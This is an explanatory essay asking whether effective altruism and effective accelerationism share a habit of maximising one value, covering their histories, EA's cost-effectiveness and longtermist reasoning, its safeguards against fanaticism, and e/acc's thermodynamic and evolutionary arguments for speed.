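# Do effective altruism and accelerationism share a dangerous habit of maximising one value?

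## The two movements and the charge against them

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and who act on what they find. Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") began online in 2022, and its supporters want technology, markets and machine intelligence to advance as fast as possible. The two movements are rivals, especially over artificial intelligence. Many effective altruists fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, while accelerationists think that fear slows progress.

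Some critics think that effective altruism and accelerationism, though rivals, make the same mistake. They say both movements reduce the many things people care about to one quantity and then try to maximise it.

### Effective altruism

EA's central idea is older than its name. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer published an essay about a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past would surely jump in, even if it ruined their shoes. Singer argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position every day, because a modest donation can save a stranger's life. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) recalls that the example helped inspire the Oxford students who founded the movement.

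Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) traces EA to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The name came in December 2011. According to MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, seventeen people chose it democratically while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, from options that included "utilitarian" and "do-gooder".

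Effective altruists compare the possible uses of their money more than most donors do. Dragicevic (2022), in *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism*, imagines a newspaper graphic that moves readers to pay for guide dogs in the United States. Training one dog costs $40,000. On Dragicevic's figures, the same money would buy surgery that cures more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. The readers have done some good, but an effective altruist asks what else their money could have done. Dragicevic also cites a study of more than 100 health programmes in which the best did about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst.

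Singer estimates that effective altruism has tens of thousands of members. Through GiveWell, which evaluates charities, they have directed $1.4 billion to programmes that GiveWell expects to save over 340,000 lives. Others work on farm-animal welfare, and a growing number work on AI. Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) reports that the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

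### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the e/acc movement. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that some of his peers approved, some objected and several asked what e/acc was. On 10 July Jezos and a co-author who signs as bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which refers readers to an "original post" by someone called Swarthy. Studio Dirt reports that supporters describe the movement as leaderless, though Jezos was always its most recognisable figure. Forbes later revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and former Google engineer.

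The word "accelerationism" has a longer history. In the 1990s the English philosopher Nick Land described capitalism and technology as a process that feeds on itself and that people cannot steer. Jezos and bayeslord share Land's idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, as they say in a footnote. They also hope that intelligence will spread beyond Earth, and they strongly prefer competition to top-down control.

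e/acc was hostile to EA from the start. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. "pmarca" is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who brought similar ideas to a much larger audience that October with a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". In *P(doom)*, Mathur (2026) names Andreessen as a co-founder of e/acc, but the founding posts carry other people's names.

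### From Twitter to the Pentagon

Outsiders learned of each movement through a corporate crisis, as Molly White points out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. People beyond Silicon Valley began to hear about EA during the rise and fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was EA's best-known champion. FTX collapsed in November 2022, six months after the first e/acc announcement, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

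That same month, November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back within days. The phrase "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream in the aftermath. *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* treats the popular account, in which effective altruists on the board fought accelerationists on the staff, as one of several stories that spread because the board had not satisfactorily explained what it did. The episode is weak evidence about either movement.

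The public quarrel began in autumn 2026, when Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other industry leaders warned about AI and called for slower development. President Trump replied that the idea of an AI takeover was a hoax. In mid-September the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, placed organisations linked to EA in what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026), Gold described officials casting effective altruists as the enemy. On 20 October Singer answered that the attacks revealed more about the attackers than about the movement.

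Scribner reports that the administration's main argument was that the United States would fall behind China. A person can believe that without caring about spreading intelligence through the universe, so this was not necessarily a dispute between EA and e/acc with the government on one side.

### People in neither camp

Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is well over a hundred million adults, while effective altruism has tens of thousands of adherents worldwide. Most people who share its best-known worry therefore cannot be effective altruists, and many have probably never heard of the movement.

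The organised positions don't fall into two camps either. In 2023, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* distinguished people who worry about the far future from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, objected to pitting "AI ethics" against "AI alignment", which they called a caricature of both. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously and wants evidence of real impact, but rejects EA's way of setting priorities. *A guide to the AI tribes* notes that Steve Bannon, the right-wing strategist, and Elizabeth Warren, the left-leaning senator, ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants "humanists" to take over the lead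 from effective altruists, who in Williams's view are too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines.

Membership is also fuzzy. Neither Dario Amodei nor Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist, though Time found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, points out that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. Claims about what effective altruists believe therefore deserve some suspicion, as do claims about accelerationists, whose movement grew out of Twitter and has no leader.

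### Utilitarianism, longtermism and maximising

The comparison between the movements leans on a few philosophical terms that people often use as if they meant the same thing.

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Suppose a father can spend his one free Saturday taking his daughter to the beach or driving the minibus so that twelve children from a local club can go. A utilitarian would add up the enjoyment on each side, give the daughter's no extra weight, and most likely tell him to drive the minibus. Many parents would answer that a daughter has a special claim. Effective altruists also tend to count people equally and add up benefits, but they need not agree that the total determines what is right. Dragicevic lists the idea that EA is just applied utilitarianism as a common misconception.

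Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A town council lining a landfill might have to choose between a cheap lining that will leak into the groundwater in two hundred years and an expensive one that won't. Almost everyone agrees that the people who will drink the water matter. Longtermists go further and rank protecting future people among the most important things anyone can do, because far more people may live in the future than live now. Many effective altruists who work on AI reason this way. Accelerationists also appeal to future generations, arguing, in Prospect's summary, that AI will save lives and that we therefore owe it to those generations to hurry.

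Value monists think that only one kind of thing is good in itself, while value pluralists think that several kinds are and that none reduces to another. Suppose a woman promises her dying grandmother to keep a box of letters that nobody will ever read, and nobody would find out if she threw them away. If the monist's one good is well-being, then to explain why she should keep the letters, the monist has to find somebody whose life goes better because she does. The pluralist can say that loyalty matters too.

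Maximising means choosing the option that scores highest on some measure, and the quantity measured is called the maximand. A renter who views forty flats and takes the one with the shortest commute is maximising, while one who takes the first flat within half an hour of work is settling for good enough. A third renter may want the best flat but refuse to lie to the landlord about owning a dog. This renter is following a side-constraint, a rule that a person will not break even for a better overall result.

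Recognising only one value (monism) is different from maximising. A renter who scores flats on price, daylight and quiet, weights the scores and takes the flat with the highest total has several values and still maximises, though a strict pluralist would object that the weights already reduce the three values to a single measure. A renter who cares only about quiet and takes the first quiet flat has one value and does not maximise. A critic therefore cannot establish that a movement's members maximise just by showing that it recognises a single value, and a defender cannot rule it out by listing several.

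### One supreme value, one supreme power

"Singleton-style ideology" is a convenient label for the outlook that critics attribute to both movements, but it is not an established term. It also conflates the idea that one value outranks every other with the idea that one power should stand above every other. Only the idea about power is connected to the source of the word "singleton".

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". By his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. A world government would not qualify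 if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

Bostrom argues that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which many independent powers each act sensibly but together produce a disaster. The main danger, he says, is that a bad singleton would ruin the whole of civilisation. When a single country adopts a ruinous system today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. Under a bad singleton those remedies would disappear, and surveillance might make the arrangement permanent. Bostrom forecast that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and said that it could be good, bad or neutral.

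The definition doesn't specify what the agency values. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain a huge variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a single power can coexist with many values. He also counts a world as a singleton if all its advanced cultures have come to hold the same values, even if nobody rules it. Under this very broad usage, a goal that everyone shares makes a singleton by definition. Critics who fear tyranny must mean something narrower, namely a government, company or machine that can overrule everybody else.

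### Three claims that can come apart

The charge against EA and e/acc rests on three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that each movement has a single value. This concerns what particular people believe and do, and it might be true of only one of the movements. Evidence that they resemble each other in some other way will not establish it. Mathur, for instance, borrows the acronym TESCREAL, which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a bundle of seven futurist movements, and argues that the AI rivals share an assumption that AI will become powerful enough to run weapons, management and surveillance. But people can share that forecast and still want quite different things from AI.

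Another version of the charge is that maximising one value destroys the rest. This would apply to a school or a factory as much as to a movement. A head teacher who cares only about exam results may well cut music lessons, but a runner who cares only about a marathon time will probably also end up with a healthier heart. Whether other values suffer seems to depend on how they are connected to the one being maximised and how intensely someone pursues it.

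The last is that a single goal leads to a single centre of power. Every firm in a competitive market can chase profit without any of them ruling the rest, and a king who conquers for faith, glory and revenue can still end up ruling everyone. Some critics raise a concern about power that doesn't depend on this claim. In a 2026 Huxiu interview, *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘*, the Chinese scholar Zheng Ge says that accelerationism and EA both leave decisions about technology to a small elite and treat democratic deliberation as friction. His complaint is about who decides, so it would apply even if the elite had many values.

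If members of both movements hold several values and respect firm limits, a warning about single-minded maximisers may be sound but not apply to them. Jezos and bayeslord also argued against top-down control from the beginning, so a critic who makes the accusation about power against e/acc has to show that the movement's programme would concentrate power despite what the two of them want.

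## The effective altruist case for doing the most good

Effective altruists acknowledge that they maximise. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill notes that all five earlier definitions he quotes involve maximising, and he keeps the idea in his own. He defines effective altruism as studying how to "maximize the good with a given unit of resources" and then acting on the answer. He adds that effective altruists tentatively understand "the good" in "impartial welfarist terms". Whether effective altruism reduces everything people care about to one quantity depends a good deal on how seriously its members take those qualifications.

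### What the definition commits people to

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism concerns how well people choose where to give their money, not how much they give. A nurse who gives £200 a year and tries hard to find the charity that will do the most with it fits the definition, even if she spends the rest of her spare money on holidays. Singer has asked for more, writing that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can. MacAskill left out any such duty. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% didn't want the definition to mention sacrifice, and he also hoped that people with quite different moral views could take part.

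Few effective altruists seem to try to maximise the good in everything they do. A contributor to *What is effective altruism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that professional effective altruists write a lot of fan fiction, which is unlikely to be the way to do the most good with their time. The same contributor would pay far more to save their own baby than somebody else's.

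"Impartial" means that it makes no difference whose well-being is at stake. In *Effective Altruism*, MacAskill and Pummer (2020) imagine three people, Anya, Basilio and Chloe, who have 1, 10 and 100 units of well-being. If Anya and Chloe swapped places, the outcome would be just as good. Impartiality rules out favouring compatriots, but a donor may still give priority to whoever is worst off, on the grounds that an extra unit matters more to anyone who has only one. A utilitarian, who cares only about the total, would give no such priority.

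"Welfarist" means that only well-being counts as good. MacAskill, who wrote the definition, doesn't expect the community to fund art or biodiversity as ends in themselves. He also doesn't expect members to put right an injustice if they could do more good overall by working on something else. This gives some support to critics who say that EA works with a single value.

MacAskill treats welfarism as a working assumption. He thinks that, in the world as it is, the best ways to promote well-being are roughly the best ways to promote the good, even if the good includes other things. Someone who values ancient forests for their own sake could agree, because they might think money does the most good when spent on well-being while children still die of malaria for lack of cheap medicine. MacAskill says he would change the definition of effective altruism if the movement's members came to think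 otherwise. He didn't let everyone use their own idea of the good because a white supremacist could then qualify as an effective altruist. Still, an assumption that guides every grant can affect decisions much as a permanent belief would, even if everyone who holds it calls it provisional.

People who agree that only well-being counts can also disagree about how to add it up. Suppose preventing a mild headache is worth 0.01 units and preventing a death is worth 1,000. Simple addition then favours preventing 200,001 headaches over saving two lives. MacAskill and Pummer note that many people reject that result however many headaches there are. Most of them would still save a very large number of people from losing their legs before saving two from death. EA requires only the weaker idea that both the number of people who benefit and the amount each person benefits matter.

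### Why refusing to compare costs lives

MacAskill and Pummer base their positive case on the modest claim that everyone has some reason to benefit other people and that, other things being equal, a bigger benefit gives a stronger reason. People who believe in duties or virtues can accept this as easily as utilitarians can. The claim becomes demanding only when money is limited and some uses of it do far more good than others.

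Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, argued that health programmes differ enormously in cost-effectiveness. Dragicevic's comparison of guide dogs with eye surgery and the 15,000-fold gap between the best and worst programmes both go back to Ord's work. To compare treatments for different illnesses, Ord used the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which adds the years a person loses by dying early to the years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. If a disease makes someone deaf for their last ten years and kills them five years early, and deafness has a weight of one third, the loss is about 8.3 DALYs.

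Ord then compared five ways of fighting HIV and AIDS. On the estimates he used, educating high-risk groups did 1,400 times as much good per dollar as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS. Across 108 health interventions, the median averted 5 DALYs for every $1,000 and the best averted 300. An official who moved money from the median programme to the best one would therefore do about sixty times as much good with the same money.

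He also argued that this should matter to people who care about fairness or rights. If one programme would save a thousand people and another would save ten thousand for the same price, funding the first lets nine thousand more people die, usually without protecting anybody's rights.

The raw figures exaggerate the differences, however, as 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness* (2023) explains. 80,000 Hours is a careers-advice organisation inside the movement, so it had little motive to shrink the numbers. It found a similar lopsided pattern in most of the studies it gathered on health, education, social policy and climate. In the larger collections, the top 2.5% of programmes did 8 to 20 times as much good per dollar as the mean. But a programme that ranks highest has probably benefited from some luck in measurement, and will tend to look worse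 when measured again. The health data behind Ord's paper put malaria nets at 90 DALYs averted per $1,000, but by 2022 GiveWell's estimates implied about 6.

The choice of comparison also inflates the gap. It sets the best programme against the worst, but nobody sets out to fund the worst, and a donor who picked at random would on average get the mean. After these corrections, 80,000 Hours estimated that the best measurable programmes in a field are 3 to 10 times as effective as the mean. Programmes that are hard to measure, such as research and lobbying, might widen the range considerably. In one survey, global-health experts gave a higher median estimate, that the best charity does about 100 times as much good as the average one. The 15,000-fold gap is therefore a poor guide to how much more good a sensible donor can do by choosing well. Even if the best programme is only three times as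 effective as the average, a donor who funds an average one saves one person instead of three.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives current estimates of the average cost per life saved for the best-evidenced programmes: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine that prevents malaria, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and $5,500 for malaria nets. A net costs about $6, but most children who sleep under one would have survived anyway, so a charity has to hand out hundreds of nets for each death it prevents.

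GiveWell (2021), in a guide it updated in November 2025, describes two grants it made in March 2024 for the same malaria medicine. The grant in Borno, Nigeria, would save a life for around $3,500. The grant in Togo, where treating each child cost twice as much, would save one for around $6,500. Suppose a donor has $1 million and wants to treat the two places equally.

| How the donor spends $1 million | Lives saved in Borno | Lives saved in Togo | Total |
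|---|---|---|---|
| All of it in Borno | 286 | 0 | 286 |
| Half in each place | 143 | 77 | 220 |

The even split costs about 66 lives. An effective altruist would ask what the donor has gained in return.

GiveWell nevertheless funded both places. Maximising often leads to spreading money around, because the best opportunities can use only so much of it. In one GiveWell illustration, the first $1 million of nets goes to the most malarial areas and saves 200 lives, while the next $2 million saves only 250. Once the first areas have their nets, money may do more good in another country.

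Borno and Togo also differ by less than a factor of two, whereas Ord's reply to people who care about fairness relied on much larger gaps. Very few other considerations could outweigh the difference when one option does a hundred times as much good as another, but when the ratio is less than two to one, a donor who thinks that Togo has a claim of its own isn't being careless with lives. GiveWell itself doesn't treat its models as exact. It rounds each cost up to the nearest $500, and although it combines benefits such as fewer deaths and better economic prospects into one score, it also weighs factors outside that score, including how well an organisation would cope with a surprise.

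### From malaria nets to the far future

MacAskill's definition doesn't require the people who benefit to be alive today, and a person born in the year 3000 counts as much as one born today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) conclude that the most important feature of today's actions is their effect on the far future, meaning roughly everything more than a century away. This is a stronger claim than ordinary longtermism, the view that the far future is one key priority among others.

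Their argument uses expected value, the average of an option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of ten lives. Their benchmark is malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. They then look for something that does more for people in the far future, and one of their candidates is searching for asteroids.

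According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, $1.2 billion would pay to detect all the remaining asteroids more than ten kilometres across, which would cut the chance of human extinction over the next century by one in 300 billion. That is about a thousand times less likely than winning the American Powerball jackpot with a single ticket. But extinction would also prevent every later life, and the calculation assumes an expected future population of a trillion trillion. A one-in-300-billion chance of saving that many lives is worth around 3 trillion lives in expectation, or roughly 300,000 for each $100 spent. On these figures, the asteroid search does about twelve million times as much good per dollar as malaria nets.

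Almost all of that advantage comes from the assumed size of the future population. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios range from humanity staying on Earth for a million years, with about 100 trillion future lives, to digital minds spreading across the galaxy, with 10⁴⁵. If the expected population were only the 100 trillion of the Earthbound scenario, the asteroid search would save about 0.00003 expected lives per $100, and malaria nets would save 900 times as many.

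Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the largest scenario a person gives any credence to tends to drive the result of any such average. If someone became 50% confident that there would be no future people, their estimate would only halve, but a 1% chance of a very long and crowded future can multiply it by a hundred. They think it would be overconfident to rule out space settlement or digital minds altogether, and these scenarios dominate the estimate of anyone who doesn't rule them out.

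Maximising expected value leads to a worry that philosophers call fanaticism. For any project that will almost certainly save a thousand people, somebody can describe another with a minute chance of a payoff so large that its expected value is higher. A donor who always maximises expected value could repeatedly pass over dying children for projects that will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and that their argument may not work without it. MacAskill and Pummer answer that EA as such is not committed to any way of calculating expected goodness, and that finding the right method is part of the project. This protects the definition of EA, but it is little help to a donor who has to decide now where to send $100.

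Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know enough about the far future to plan for it. Treating a child for worms might lead, through a long chain of accidents, to the rise of a dictator a century later. MacAskill and Pummer reply that not treating the child is just as likely to do so, as far as anyone can tell, so such remote possibilities give no reason to act either way. This answer is convincing for the child with worms, but it means that longtermists need some actual reason to believe their projects make a better future more likely. Greaves and Tarsney suggest in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal version of longtermism, not the more expansive one that some longtermists hold.

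DoraHacks' *Three Futures of Effective Altruism* discusses a complaint by the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Brian McElwee that EA favours either small, proven projects, such as malaria nets, or huge, speculative ones, such as preventing asteroid strikes, and neglects a "missing middle" of causes such as tax reform. MacAskill points to members who have campaigned for freer migration, new voting systems and an end to caged-hen farming. If the neglect is real, he would call it a mistake in applying EA, since an effective altruist ought to fund a tax reform that did more good than malaria nets.

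### How effective altruists limit maximising

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, has warned that maximising is perilous, and the movement's philosophers have proposed several ways to stop one calculation from deciding everything. The simplest is a side-constraint. MacAskill and Pummer considered the objection that a person who always tried to do the most good might have to lie, steal or neglect their family. They weren't satisfied with the reply that nobody has to be an effective altruist all the time, because a perfect effective altruist would still break the rules. So they added to the definition that effective altruists try to do the most good "without violating constraints".

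The constraint rules out some options before people rank the rest. Suppose a charity director can choose between an honest appeal that will raise enough to save eight lives and an appeal with a faked photograph that will save ten. The director rejects the faked appeal and picks the best remaining option, and would do so even if the photograph could save a thousand lives. However, MacAskill and Pummer do not give a full list of constraints. MacAskill says that nobody should have to violate someone's rights for the greater good, but he leaves open whether people may also refuse to act against their own integrity. Bankman-Fried's fraud also showed that including a constraint in a definition does not ensure that people follow it.

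Other methods assume that nobody knows which moral theory is correct. A person might be 60% confident that only the number of lives saved matters, and 40% confident that deceiving donors is a grave wrong. One way to act under moral uncertainty is to score each option under each theory, weight the scores by confidence in that theory, and choose the option with the highest total. The director's choice might look like this, with invented scores.

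| Appeal | Score if only lives count (60% confidence) | Score if deception is a grave wrong (40% confidence) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Faked photograph | 10 | −20 | −2 |

The honest appeal is the better choice by a wide margin, even though the director thinks the theory favouring the fake is more likely to be true. The fake would be the better choice only if the director's confidence in the theory opposed to it fell below about 7%.

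The −20 is awkward because the two theories do not share a scale. Somebody has to decide how many lives a lie is worth, and that decision can determine the answer. Weighting by confidence can also bring fanaticism back. A theory that puts a trillion trillion future lives at stake would outweigh every rival, even for a person who thought it only 1% likely to be true.

Bostrom and Ord's moral parliament is partly a way around this. A person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory gets seats in proportion to their confidence in it. The delegates then bargain and vote on what to do. Delegates for a theory with 10% of the seats might support the majority's choice of disease to fight if the majority gives up the faked photograph. Delegates who think the fate of the galaxy depends on an issue can bargain harder over it, but they get no extra seats. To keep a 51% majority from ignoring everyone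 else, the delegates negotiate as though a lottery would settle each vote, with odds that match the votes cast. The parliament would be hard to run in practice, since nobody has agreed how the bargaining should work or what counts as a separate theory.

Funders can use a cruder method called worldview diversification. They divide their money between worldviews, which are combinations of moral values and beliefs about how the world works, and then try to do the most good within each share. Open Philanthropy adopted this method to choose between causes. A foundation with $100 million might reserve $50 million for people alive now, $30 million for the long-term future and $20 million for animals. A persuasive argument about asteroids could then change how it spends the $30 million, but not the other $70 million.

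Raw expected-value calculations give funders little reason to divide their budgets between causes. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a funder who moves $100 from asteroid detection to malaria nets gives up 300,000 expected lives and gains 0.025. Anyone who still wants to divide the money must distrust the figures or think that expected lives saved aren't all that matters. MacAskill and Pummer describe a possible reason for the second view, which is that two very different achievements, such as preventing a malaria death and sparing animals from factory farms, may not be exactly equal even though neither is better than the other. A funder could then look for the best option within each cause without ranking all the options on a single scale.

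### Whether the safeguards belong to the idea

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, published in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan traces MacAskill's main claim, that people should do the most good they can, to the utilitarian tradition. A critic who accepts this link may suspect that the movement's safeguards don't follow from its core idea, since "do the most good" gives no reason to refuse a profitable lie or to fund a cause that scores lower. On this view, effective altruists have noticed that their principle leads to conclusions they don't want to accept, and have borrowed limits from other ethical theories.

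Effective altruists can reply that safeguards such as moral parliaments and divided budgets are part of trying carefully to do the most good, because one of the things they are unsure about is what "the good" is. A person who might be wrong about values would be reckless to stake everything on one theory, just as an investor who might be wrong about the economy would be reckless to put all their savings into one company.

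The reply works well for those two methods but not for side-constraints, because uncertainty can give strong reasons against a lie but cannot rule it out. In the photograph example, a director who was 95% sure that only lives matter would use the fake, which a side-constraint would forbid.

Constraints therefore have to come from outside the maximising idea, which need not be a flaw. A charity shop manager who wants to raise as much money as possible still won't sell stolen goods, and nobody thinks that the ban has to follow from wanting the money. MacAskill and Pummer can say something similar, because they present EA as a project that people pursue alongside their other moral commitments. But the protection is then only as strong as those commitments. An effective altruist who believes firmly in honesty will keep to it, but for one who has come to think that only well-being matters, the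 phrase "without violating constraints" rules out a lie that would increase well-being without giving any reason to accept that rule.

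## The accelerationist case for speed and growth

Accelerationists have argued for speed in two different ways. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours growing civilisations. Marc Andreessen argues that technology has historically made people's lives longer and richer, so delaying it causes deaths. A person who rejects Verdon's physics can still accept Andreessen's argument.

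### From heat to capitalism

Verdon's argument is about free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. A lukewarm bath holds more heat than a cup of boiling water, but it can't power an engine in an equally warm room, because an engine needs heat to flow from somewhere hot to somewhere cooler. Physicists write free energy as F = U − TS, where U is energy, T is temperature and S is entropy, roughly a measure of the system's disorder. Living things use up free energy and give off heat, which raises the entropy of their surroundings. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* (December 2023), Verdon describes life as a state that maintains itself by acquiring and consuming free energy.

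That much is ordinary science, but *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Jezos and bayeslord, goes much further. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which says that matter receiving a steady supply of energy from outside can rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing the energy and releasing it as heat. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. On their account, life copies itself because two organisms use up free energy faster than one, and evolution is a special case of the same process.

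Intelligence does the same job faster. A species of bird might need thousands of generations to evolve a beak that can crack a new kind of nut, while a clever crow can learn in an afternoon to drop the nut on a road. Groups of intelligent creatures, such as companies and states, compete for resources as "meta-organisms". In a capitalist economy, resources tend to go to the groups that are useful to everyone else. If a bakery finds an oven that bakes the same bread with half the gas, it grows, and its rivals copy the oven or close. Jezos and bayeslord therefore see capitalism as a kind of intelligence that finds energy and uses it to expand civilisation.

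They advise following the "will of the universe" and speeding the process up. They have no particular loyalty to human bodies, and they expect intelligence to move into machines to reach the free energy beyond the solar system, where most of it lies. They don't worry that the machines might think without feeling anything, because they expect such "zombies" to lose out to conscious minds. They offer no evidence for this, and if they are wrong, their programme could fill the galaxy with machines that feel nothing.

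### What England's physics shows

England builds on a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. It compares the probability that a small system goes through some process with the probability that it goes through the same process in reverse:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^S

Here S is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. The process is about 2.7 times as likely to run forwards as backwards if S is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if S is 10. A shattering wine glass produces vastly more entropy, so nobody has ever seen the pieces jump back together.

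In a 2013 paper on self-replication, England used this kind of reasoning to calculate the minimum heat that something must give off to copy itself at a given speed. Dissipative adaptation extends the idea to matter that repeatedly receives energy from outside, such as molecules under a flickering light. If the molecules absorb a lot of energy and shed it as heat while moving into a new arrangement, they are unlikely to move back. Over time they may collect in arrangements that look well suited to the light. England and his colleagues have seen something like this in computer simulations of simple chemical mixtures, but nobody has shown that life began this way.

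Jezos and bayeslord use the theory to compare one future with another, whereas Crooks's equation compares a process with its own reversal. The equation can rank two futures only if one also knows how likely each is to run backwards. If those probabilities were equal, the future that produced more entropy would be exponentially more likely, but they usually aren't. A can of petrol would produce far more entropy by burning than by sitting in a garage, yet it can sit there for twenty years if nobody lights it. England's work therefore doesn't show that matter always ends up doing whatever uses the most energy.

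The theory also doesn't single out civilisation, since a forest fire can release in an afternoon the energy that trees took a century to store. Jezos and bayeslord extend the theory from molecules to markets by analogy, since England derived nothing about companies.

Some supporters seem not to need this part of the argument. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) mostly supports following the "will of the universe" but suggests that explaining life and consciousness will require new physics. It also reports that Verdon calls e/acc a framework that people can adapt, as programmers adapt open-source software.

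### Fisher's theorem and the case for variety

Jezos and bayeslord also borrow from biology to argue that competition works better than central planning. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. According to the theorem, selection raises a population's average fitness, or success in leaving offspring, at a rate equal to the heritable variance in fitness (strictly, the additive genetic variance). Variance measures how much individuals differ. If bacteria pass their fitness on exactly, their average fitness rises in one generation by the variance divided by the average.

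| Offspring each bacterium leaves | Average | Variance | Average in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leave 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half leave 1, half leave 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Half leave 0, half leave 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The three populations start with the same average, but only the varied ones improve. Jezos and bayeslord apply this to society. If a ministry makes every school teach reading the same way, nobody will find out that another way works better. Both writers are excited by the idea of an archipelago of small states with different rules, competing for members and money.

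They say that average fitness changes in proportion to variance, but Fisher's theorem applies only to heritable differences. If some plants in a field grow taller because they stand in better soil, breeding from them won't improve the crop. Similarly, if some companies do well through luck, their rivals gain nothing by copying them. The theorem also describes only the change that selection causes, so a population's average fitness can still fall if the climate changes or harmful mutations build up.

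Another difficulty is that selection can run out of variety to act on. In the last row of the table, after one generation every bacterium leaves four offspring, so selection can do nothing more. A market that one winner takes over has the same problem, and anyone who values variety may have to protect it from competition.

Jezos and bayeslord also object to planning on grounds that don't depend on Fisher. They argue that planners rely on simple models of a chaotic system, and that information degrades on its way up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance wouldn't help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to models a human could understand. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon said he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is important. In his view, a central authority that receives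 little information should make few decisions, as a central bank does when it sets one interest rate.

Hsu suggested that people who fear AI might answer the argument from variety by welcoming as much variety as possible, provided that the chance of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that this isn't possible, because suppressing the extremes also suppresses the unpredictable inventions that produce most progress. He has a point about ordinary inventions. If ninety out of a hundred start-ups fail, their investors lose money and everyone else keeps the benefits of the other ten. But if one of the hundred could fail in a way that kills everybody, that failure would leave no population for selection to improve.

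### Why follow the will of the universe?

Even if Jezos and bayeslord were right that the universe favours growing civilisations, it wouldn't follow that people should help them grow. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. A reader of the founding notes made the same objection with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, on the grounds that the universe wills her to die and return her nutrients to the soil.

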